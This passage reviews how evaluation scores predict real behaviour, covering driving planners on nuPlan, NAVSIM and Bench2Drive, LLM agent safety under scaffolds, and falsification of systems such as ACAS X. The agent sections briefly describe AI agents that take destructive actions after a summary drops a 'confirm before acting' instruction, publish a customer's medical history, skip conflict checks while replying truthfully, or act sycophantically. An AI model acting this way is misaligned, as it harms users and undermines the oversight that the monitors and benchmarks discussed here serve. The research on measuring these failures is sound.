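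$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, compounding error raises the expected number of mistakes from 0.1 to about 5. A planner that can steer back to the lane avoids most of this error, but an open-loop score does not measure whether a planner can do this.

Recorded traffic also does not react. If the car brakes earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. If it cuts in sharply, the recorded car behind continues as recorded, and the manoeuvre looks safer than it was. Some closed-loop simulators also replay recorded traffic, so a test can include the effect of the car's actions on its own position but omit their effect on other drivers.

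Finally, displacement error penalises any departure from the human driver's path, even a valid one. Suppose half of all drivers pass a traffic island two metres to the left of its centre and half pass two metres to the right. A planner that always goes left has a squared error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 8. A planner that drives straight into the island scores better, with a squared error of 4 every time. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this penalty among the structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree.

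### Early evidence from steering and planning

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with how often it reached its destination. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between the two had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two networks with similar steering errors, one crashed in every trial, typically by mistiming a turn, while the other completed most trials.

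Better recordings raised the correlation, to 0.54 when the drives included deliberate steering disturbances and to 0.77 with images from two extra cameras facing 30 degrees left and right. Those images resemble what a car sees when it is pointing the wrong way, so they test some of the situations that compounding error produces. Changing the error formula helped less. Using absolute instead of squared error raised the correlation to 0.61, and summing errors over successive frames, which ought to catch a steady drift, brought no further improvement.

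Five years later, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two kinds of score conflicted. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, which gives planners the true positions of other road users. Its open-loop score (out of 100) depends on how closely the planner's eight-second forecast matches the human driver's path. Its closed-loop scores depend on collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules over 15 seconds of simulated driving.

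| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |

IDM, a simple rule from 2000, follows the lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. PDM-Open is a small network that receives the centre line of the lane and the car's recent motion, but no information about other road users. It had the best open-loop score in the comparison. In one scenario, the human changed to a lane that IDM did not choose, so IDM scored badly in open loop although it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its errors accumulated and it drove off the road.

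PDM-Closed simulates 15 possible plans and picks the best using criteria much like nuPlan's own, so this similarity must account for part of its high closed-loop score. PDM-Hybrid adds a learned correction only to positions more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so both planners drive identically, even though the correction doubled the open-loop score.

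*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the benchmark's own paper, notes that nuPlan's reactive vehicles follow a rule similar to IDM, which may favour IDM as a planner. But IDM did about as well against replayed traffic, so this cannot be the main explanation for its closed-loop score. For the four planners in the table, switching between replayed and reactive traffic changed the closed-loop score by at most four points, although a version of IDM with a tenth of the acceleration scored 12 points lower in reactive traffic. Neither type of traffic is realistic. Dauner and colleagues describe the replayed vehicles as too aggressive and the reactive ones as too passive.

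### Planning without cameras

Also in 2023, Zhai, Feng and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a small network that used no camera or laser data. It received only the car's speed, acceleration and recent path, plus a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its displacement error on nuScenes was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading planner that uses cameras. The command revealed part of the path the network had to predict, because it was derived from the human driver's movement over the next three seconds. Without the command, the error was 0.35 metres, still lower than VAD's.

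In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) also removed the recent path and again got 0.35 metres. They traced much of the result to the data, since 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is nearly always right. When they fed blank images to VAD, it could no longer detect anything, but its plans hardly changed. The network without cameras did worse on a different measure. Its plans crossed the edge of the road 2.9% of the time, compared with 1.6% for UniAD, which, like VAD, uses cameras.

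*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) lists the camera-free network with no successful routes on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The network also does badly in open loop on Bench2Drive's recordings, which contain harder situations than nuScenes. *ReAL-AD* (2025) reports a displacement error of 3.39 metres for the network on these recordings, compared with 0.84 metres for the paper's own planner. The nuScenes result is therefore partly due to weak test data. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop evaluation on these grounds, arguing that the problem lies in the choice of data and metrics.

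### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tries to keep the low cost of open-loop testing but replace displacement error. A planner receives real sensor data and produces one four-second plan. A simulator moves the car along that plan while the other road users follow their recordings, and the planner gets no chance to revise it. The score is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

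NC measures whether the plan avoids causing a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. The other terms are progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). A plan that makes half of the possible progress but is otherwise perfect scores $9.5/12 \approx 0.79$, and one that leaves the road scores 0. A plan can take a different lane from the human and still score 1.

Bench2Drive consists of 220 short CARLA routes, each with one dangerous situation. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route the car completes by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits one other vehicle and completes 80% of the route scores $80 \times 0.6 = 48$.

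| Evaluation | Planner experiences the results of its actions | Other traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error on nuScenes | no | no |
| NAVSIM | no | no |
| nuPlan, replayed traffic | yes | no |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | yes | yes, by a simple rule |
| Bench2Drive | yes | yes |

### Eight planners on both benchmarks

In May 2026, Yiru Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published results to test whether NAVSIM scores predict Bench2Drive scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* starts with 15 planners, eight of which had complete results.

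| Planner | NAVSIM score | Driving score | Squared rank difference | Progress | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.0 (2) | 1 | 91.3 | 98.6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.2 (1) | 1 | 88.6 | 98.5 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.8 (5) | 4 | 84.3 | 99.5 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.2 (3) | 1 | 82.3 | 98.3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.9 (4) | 1 | 81.8 | 98.1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.7 (6) | 0 | 81.9 | 98.5 |
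| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 60.0 (7) | 0 | 78.7 | 98.3 |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.8 (8) | 0 | 78.8 | 97.8 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.90.$$

#### SafeDrive's lower rank

SafeDrive has the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision scores of all eight, but it ranks only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which leads to penalties for driving too slowly and running out of time. Their data fit this explanation poorly. The driving scores come from a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately, as efficiency, and allows more time for each route. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both drive better in closed loop.

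SafeDrive's driving score is 7 points below Hydra-NeXt's, and chance may explain part of the gap. The same planner's score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and most of the published scores come from single runs. SafeDrive may also recover badly from its own errors, and NAVSIM does not test recovery. A breakdown of SafeDrive's failed routes would help explain the gap.

#### Progress and collisions as predictors

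Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress had the highest rank correlation with the driving score, at 0.83. Collision avoidance had only 0.45, but this doesn't mean that avoiding collisions matters less. Seven of the eight planners have collision scores between 97.8 and 98.6, so their order depends on roughly a hundred of NAVSIM's 12,000 test scenes. Progress scores range from 78.7 to 91.3, which makes the planners easier to rank. Without SafeDrive, the one planner with a clearly different collision score, the correlation for collision avoidance rises to about 0.67.

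Progress also affects the driving score directly, through the share of the route completed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a slightly slow car could also miss a green light, fall behind and eventually run out of time. This is more plausible on a long drive than on Bench2Drive routes, which are only about 150 metres long.

#### Displacement error

For displacement error, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score over seven planners. The numbers they print give a different result. The squared rank differences sum to 64, so

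$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 64}{7 \times 48} \approx -0.14.$$

A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller error should go with better driving. With seven planners, a rank correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither value differs reliably from zero. Without TCP, which has by far the largest error and the worst driving score, the correlation becomes positive, at about 0.37.

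The contrast with 0.90 is also inexact, because only three planners appear in both comparisons and the driving scores here do include penalties for slow driving. Those penalties lower Hydra-NeXt's score from 73.9 to 65.9.

#### What eight planners can show

The approximate 95% confidence interval for the 0.90 correlation runs from about 0.55 to 0.98, which is good evidence of a positive relationship but leaves its strength uncertain. The correlation is also high partly because the planners vary widely in quality. Among the five with the best NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation is 0.60. Rankings of object detectors similarly agreed less once the weak detectors were removed.

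The planners differ in network design, sensors and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing any one of these. It also includes only planners whose developers chose to publish results on both benchmarks. The relationship may weaken if developers start tuning specifically for NAVSIM. PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid illustrate this problem for nuPlan's open-loop score, since they drive identically but score differently on it. *NAVSIM* does provide some independent support. In tests with nuPlan's simulator, the NAVSIM score tracked closed-loop results better than the displacement-based score did.

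### One architecture at many sizes

The robotaxi company Waymo removed most of these differences by changing only the scale of training. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained one type of network on 447,000 hours of driving, in sizes from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. The training task was to predict the movements of several road users. The prediction loss $L$ on held-out recordings fell with training compute $C$ as

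$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + L_\infty, \qquad b < 0,$$

where $L_\infty$ is a floor that more compute does not lower.

They then briefly trained the networks to follow a route and let each drive in 30-second simulations, producing a new plan every tenth of a second. Some of the other road users followed recordings and others reacted. The number of failed scenarios $\eta$ fell along a curve of the same form, $\eta(C) = a' C^{b'} + K$. Eliminating $C$ from the two formulas gives

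$$\eta = K + k\,(L - L_\infty)^{\,b'/b}$$

for some constant $k$. On this fit, a lower open-loop loss always goes with fewer closed-loop failures.

A scenario counts as failed here if the car causes a collision or travels much further or much less far than the human driver did. The measure therefore rewards imitation, as the open-loop loss does, and a count of collisions alone might have followed that loss less closely. Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that their range of compute is too small to establish a power law for closed-loop results, so the downward trend is more certain than the exact formula. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar trend in a different simulator, where collisions and departures from the road became rarer with more training data. For networks that imitate human drivers, the improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

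The Waymo study tested only one architecture, so it can't show whether the relationship between open-loop scores and closed-loop performance holds across architectures. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that the relationship does not hold. The study's results suggest that differences in architecture and training may explain why earlier comparisons of unrelated planners found so little agreement between the two measures.

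### When an open-loop score is good enough

Open-loop scores are best suited to comparing versions of one planner that differ only in size or amount of training data. Developers can use occasional closed-loop runs to check that open-loop and closed-loop scores still rise and fall together. Changes to the planner's inputs, training objective or method of selecting a plan need separate closed-loop tests, because such changes raised the open-loop scores of PDM-Open and PDM-Hybrid without improving their driving.

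For unrelated planners, a score like NAVSIM's can weed out weak candidates before resource-intensive simulation, but it can't reliably rank the strong ones. Displacement error is a poor choice even for weeding out, at least on easy recordings. A quick check is to score a planner with no cameras on the same data. If it does well, a good score on that test is weak evidence that the other planners respond to what is on the road. Guan and colleagues recommend supporting any claim about a planner with at least one score on real recordings and one reactive closed-loop test.

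Even if open-loop scores ranked planners in the same order as closed-loop tests, they would not give failure probabilities. DriveSuprim has the highest NAVSIM score of the eight planners, 93.5 out of 100, but it completed only 60% of the Bench2Drive routes without a violation.

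## Language models and the agents built from them

Most benchmarks for language models are open-loop tests, in which the model's answer to one question has no effect on the next. Agents work in a closed loop, and they contain much more than a language model.

A scaffold consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a language model into an agent. In an agent that fixes bugs, the prompts describe the project and the task, the tools open files and run the program, and the memory records earlier steps. The control code passes the model's output to the right tool, returns the result and determines when the agent stops. Developers also set permissions, which might limit the tools to one project folder, and these are part of the system under test, as the scaffold is. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, similarly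 define an agent as a language model with modules for perceiving, acting and remembering.

One model can be a component of thousands of agents, but developers usually report its scores on standard safety benchmarks for the model alone.

### The same questions in four setups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much scaffolds change such scores. The study tested six models, in their February 2026 versions, on four benchmarks with 2,617 questions in total. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for belief in popular misconceptions. The third benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Its questions describe a user with known opinions, and a safe answer is one in which the model resists those opinions.

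The models answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- **ReAct** is a loop in which the model reasons, may use a simple tool such as a calculator, and continues from the result, for up to five rounds.
- **The critic** is the same model with different instructions. It reviews the first answer, which the model may then revise once.
- **Map-reduce** has the model split the question into sub-questions, answer each in a separate call, and combine the answers in a final call.

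This produced 60,112 scored runs. Overall, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat changes of less than 2 percentage points as negligible, and the confidence intervals for ReAct and the critic lay entirely within that range. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra unsafe answer for about every $1/0.073 \approx 14$ questions.

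The results for single models look quite different. All columns after the first show changes from direct answers, in percentage points:

| Model | Direct (%) | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
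| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |

On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same questions. Effects also cancelled out between types of question. The critic raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose answer is in the accompanying passage.

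ReAct and the critic each have a small average effect on this mix of models and questions, but a developer with one particular model and use cannot even tell from the average whether a scaffold will help or harm. Gringras also calculates that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. This comparison understates the importance of scaffolds because the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, and because a scaffold that helps one model while harming another hardly changes the average.

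The ReAct result also provides little evidence about agents that rely on tools. The scaffold called the model a second time only if the model had used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the runs with records. In the rest, ReAct was close to a direct call with a longer prompt. Another possible weakness is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without Opus, the loss from map-reduce shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear.

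### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When a model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the original questions included the options, but at each sub-question position (first, second and so on), at most five inputs did. The final call received the options and had to choose one using partial answers written without them.

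To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every sub-question, with an instruction to consider them, and ran five models on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, recovering 29 of the 32 lost answers. DeepSeek recovered 40 of 61, Mistral 22 of 35, GPT-5.2 12 of 30 and Llama 4 none of 15. Losing the options therefore seems to explain much of the drop in safe answers for most models, though the added instruction may also have helped.

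The lack of options can't be harmful in itself, because models often do better without them. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

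All four of these differences are more than five times as large as the effect of ReAct or the critic. Format even changed which model scored highest on resisting sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led in multiple-choice form, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6, but Opus led in open-ended form, with 75.0% against 60.0%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. Either way, the multiple-choice form is unrealistic, because people rarely give a working agent a list of lettered options.

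Opus and Llama 4 may have moved in opposite directions on sycophancy because their sub-questions differed in how often they repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus included these details for 50% of questions and Llama 4 for 26%. Llama 4 resisted the user 36% of the time when it left them out, compared with its direct score of 11%, while Opus resisted 19% of the time when it included them, compared with its direct score of 49%. This explanation remains a hypothesis because Gringras looked for the pattern only after seeing the results, and the questions with these details are different from the questions without them.

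The wording of a scaffold's prompts also matters, so two systems that both have a "critic" can behave quite differently. In another experiment, several scaffolds made the same four calls and differed only in their review instructions. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by no more than 4 points. Forceful instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Under the forceful instructions, models answered "unknown" more often even when the passage contained the answer.

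When prompts and tools stay the same, the control code seems to matter less. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in three agent frameworks (ready-made control code). Each model's average score varied by less than 4 points between frameworks, but differences on a single type of task could be larger. On email tasks, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 86% in one framework and 69% in another, although some of that gap may be chance, since it is the largest of many comparisons.

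### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Scaffolds can also change how capable a model appears. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on turn-based puzzle games whose rules they must work out by playing, and scores them on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, stated that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one scaffold and 70.3% with another in November 2026 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). The 100% run cost $4,100, and the other cost $24,200.

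The two scaffolds differ in how they handle memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both in connection with an earlier model, which scored 99.9% and 62.7%. In the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and compacts the record into a summary when it grows too long.

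In July, OpenAI had complained about the standard scaffold in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. It also cut off the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and enabled compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

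Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores describe a larger system that includes the model. The 70.3% describes the model with a scaffold that makes it rely on its own notes. Other models get the same scaffold, so this score is better for comparing models, much as Schreier and colleagues compared detectors by giving them all the same planner. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard approach on these grounds. But the shared scaffold may handicap OpenAI's models more than others, because it removes the retained reasoning that OpenAI trains them to work with.

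The 100% result comes from a system closer to the one customers use, since OpenAI's products have the same two memory features. It better indicates what the model can do with good support, though only in games with fixed rules. The gap of almost 30 points measures how much the added memory helps this model in these games.

Mixing the two kinds of score is misleading. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by date, lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column without naming the scaffold. The first score comes from the standard scaffold and the second from the adapter. With the standard scaffold for both models, the rise is still large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

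Compaction helps an agent in a puzzle game but can make other agents less safe. Li and Fung warn in their survey that a summary may silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then carries on without it. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents went on to take destructive actions. A short test would miss this failure because the record would never grow long enough to need a summary.

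### Omitted actions

A filter can stop a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't undo a payment that an agent has already made. Some failures also leave no sign in the agent's text. One example from Naik and colleagues is a calendar agent that creates an event without first checking for conflicts. Its reply, "Your meeting is booked for 3 pm", is true, but the user may now have two meetings at three. With $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, the specification is

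$$a_t = \text{create event} \;\Rightarrow\; a_{t'} = \text{check conflicts for some } t' < t.$$

Creating an event is not wrong in itself, so a tester needs the order of actions in the whole run to find the violation.

Naik and colleagues tested agents in 580 scenarios involving email, calendars, finance and other office work, with simulated tools. A language model scored the final response and the actions separately, and a run passed only if both were correct. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, got the response right in 82.6% of runs, the actions right in 82.8% and both right in 74.8%. In 7.8% of runs, therefore, the response was right but the actions were wrong, and a test of responses alone would have passed these runs.

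Omitted tool calls were the most common failure for every model. They made up about 47% of failures for Opus 4.5 and 37% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and Naik and colleagues concluded that stronger models tend to omit calls while weaker ones make the wrong calls. But Opus's larger share is partly due to its making fewer mistakes of other kinds. Opus had wrong actions in about 18% of scenarios and DeepSeek in 27%, so omissions occurred in roughly 8% of scenarios for Opus and 10% for DeepSeek. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit the pattern either, since it is one of the weaker models and 55% of its failures were omissions.

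Longer tasks were harder. Opus passed 82.3% of scenarios with one turn (a group of tool calls that can run in parallel), but only 51.2% of those with seven. If each turn succeeded independently with probability 0.823, only $0.823^7 \approx 26\%$ of the seven-turn runs would pass. Extrapolating from the single-turn score therefore underestimates the seven-turn pass rate here, perhaps because individual turns in long tasks are easier. Few scenarios had seven turns, so the 51.2% is uncertain.

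Developers can reduce such failures without changing the model. Naik and colleagues added checks that examine each proposed tool call before it runs, including one for skipped tools. With Opus, the checks turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and 2 of 429 successful ones into failures. The same language model wrote the scenarios, ran the checks and judged the results, which may have made the checks look more effective than they are.

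### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Suppose an office agent is allowed to read customer records, write summaries and post to the company's public website. An employee asks it for an article about a recent success. It reads a customer's file, summarises it and posts the summary, which includes the customer's medical history. The agent has permission for each kind of step, and its final message, "The article is online", is harmless, but together the steps make private medical information public.

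*PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 recorded or simulated agent runs, criticises tests that judge each action in isolation, which miss risk that builds up over a run, and tests that give a verdict only at the end, when it is too late to intervene. In the example, a monitor would need to raise the alarm after the summary and before the post. *TRACE* (2026) similarly argues that tests that examine only an agent's final text can miss damage done by an intermediate tool call, because the text may still look benign.

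However, judging whole runs is difficult. *ATBench* (2026) tested how well language models judge runs in which the harm may appear long after its cause. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of 76.7% at separating safe runs from unsafe ones, and 33.6% at identifying the source of the risk. Newer models may do better, but any failure rate measured with an automatic judge includes the judge's errors.

Agents that do well on one safety benchmark may do badly on another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks covering misuse, instructions hidden in data, and breaking rules to reach a goal. They measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have almost nothing in common. $W$ was 0.10, no better than chance. The benchmarks may each be sound but measure different things. Even so, a developer who chose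 the safest model on one would have no reason to expect it to be the safest on the others.

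## Searching for scenarios in which the system fails

Falsification searches for a scenario in which a particular system violates its specification, whereas a fixed benchmark gives every system the same tests, most of which a good system passes. A single counterexample refutes the claim that the system never fails, and engineers can replay it to find the cause, but they can't tell from it how often the system fails.

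Searching for failures can find them far more often than random simulation does. ACAS X is a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft carrying a prototype of ACAS X and found a near-collision in 18. That 18% measures how well the search worked, not how dangerous the system is. In almost six million random simulations of a later prototype, near-collisions occurred in only 0.017% of encounters.

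### Scoring how close a run came to failing

The first step is to describe scenarios with numbers that a computer can vary. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must keep its speed at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The tester sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, so each scenario is a list of ten numbers. The simulator fills in the values between those moments.

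The simulator then runs the scenario and a program scores the result. Pass or fail is too crude a score, because a thousand passed runs all look the same. Testers usually compute robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies its specification. For the speed limit, with $v_t$ for the speed at time $t$, it is

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 20} (120 - v_t).$$

With full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so $\rho = 0.4$. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, so $\rho = -0.2$. Because $\rho$ is negative, the second case is a counterexample.

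Other temporal-logic formulas work the same way. "Always" takes the lowest margin over time and "eventually" the highest. "And" takes the lower of two margins, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. The earlier run in which the pedestrian was 12, 6, 2, 0.8 and 3 metres away has a robustness of $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ for $\Box(d > 1)$.

Robustness can misdirect a search when a specification mixes units. Suppose the car must also keep its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. A run that stays 20 below the speed limit scores 20 whether it stays 1,700 or only 50 below the engine limit, so the search gets no reward for almost breaking the engine rule. Rescaling the variables helps if their ranges are known. Corso and colleagues also describe a method that scores each variable separately and learns which score to pursue.

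### Choosing the next scenario

The search then picks another scenario, runs it and scores it, repeating until it finds a violation or runs out of time. Picking scenarios at random ignores the earlier results. Making small changes to the lowest-scoring scenario so far uses those results, but the search often gets stuck where every small change raises the score, even though a very different scenario would make the system fail.

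Bayesian optimisation balances the two. After each run it fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness of every untested scenario and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. One simple rule is to subtract twice the standard deviation from each prediction and test the scenario with the lowest result. If scenario A has a predicted robustness of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and scenario B has a prediction of 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the results are 0.3 for A and −1 for B. The next test is B, which has the higher predicted robustness but is much more likely to fail. Fitting the model takes time, so *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) recommends the method for systems whose runs take a long time.

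Language models can also choose scenarios. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave one the names of the system's inputs and outputs, the earlier scenarios with their scores, and the output values at the moment that determined each score. On 14 of 21 specifications from a public competition, it needed fewer simulations on average than any existing tool, including one based on Bayesian optimisation. On six it typically succeeded at the first attempt, before it had any results to learn from. A numerical optimiser cannot use the information in names, such as that an input called "throttle" makes a car go faster. The benchmarks are public, so the model's training data may have included them, and its advantage may shrink on systems whose weaknesses are less obvious from the names.

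All these methods fix the whole scenario before the run begins. Tree search and reinforcement learning choose disturbances one step at a time. In Monte Carlo tree search, each branch of a tree is a sequence of disturbances tried so far. At each fork, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the branch's estimated reward, $N$ counts visits to the fork, $n$ counts visits to the branch, and $c$ sets how much to favour neglected branches. On reaching a new branch, it finishes the run with random disturbances and updates the estimates along the path. Other reinforcement-learning methods train a neural network to act as the adversary, for instance by driving a nearby car.

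### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used tree search to look for the most likely failure, a method they call adaptive stress testing. The reward at each step is $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, where $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance given the current state. These rewards sum to the log probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so more likely sequences score higher. The end of the run adds a large bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it did not. If the bonus is large enough, any failure outranks any safe run. A failure that needs three disturbances of probability 0.1 each scores −6.9 before the bonus, while one that needs a single disturbance of probability 0.0001 scores −9.2, so the first ranks higher.

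The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state could not be seen, so the search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds reproduced the same encounter. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), choosing seeds also avoids having to control the sensor, aircraft and pilot models explicitly.

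Several of the 18 near-collisions resulted from timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay, so one began its climb from underneath the other. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some, every aircraft received conflicting messages about which should climb, and none gained any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it. Random simulation found no near-collisions in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

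Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace, by running both in parallel and rewarding the search for finding cases where only one failed. From 2,700 starting points, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. They took some reassurance from this difference, which favors ACAS X, as random simulations do. But the search kept the ten best runs from each starting point, so many of these near-collisions are probably variants of one another. The 28 came from only 10 starting points and the 39 from 22. Neither ratio measures how much safer ACAS X is. The individual examples are more useful, and some show a drawback of the ACAS X design. It warns later to avoid unnecessary alerts, which sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

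### Unavoidable and absurd collisions

A search rewarded for any collision tends to find ones that no car could avoid, and engineers learn nothing about the car from them. The likelihood term in adaptive stress testing ranks implausible cases lower, but it works only to the extent that the probabilities are accurate. In some of the encounters Lee and colleagues found, an aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another just as they were about to pass. The simulator left out the alert about nearby traffic that real pilots would already have received, so these cases are even rarer in reality than in the model. A likely failure can also be somebody else's fault. Inattentive drivers often run into the car ahead, and there may be little that car could have done to avoid the collision.

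Validity rules deal with fault directly. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, trained an adversary to make another car crash on a simulated two-lane highway, but gave it the full reward only if it had left the other car a fair chance. When it pulls in ahead or brakes, the gap must be at least

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2b} + v_f\,\tau + d_{\min},$$

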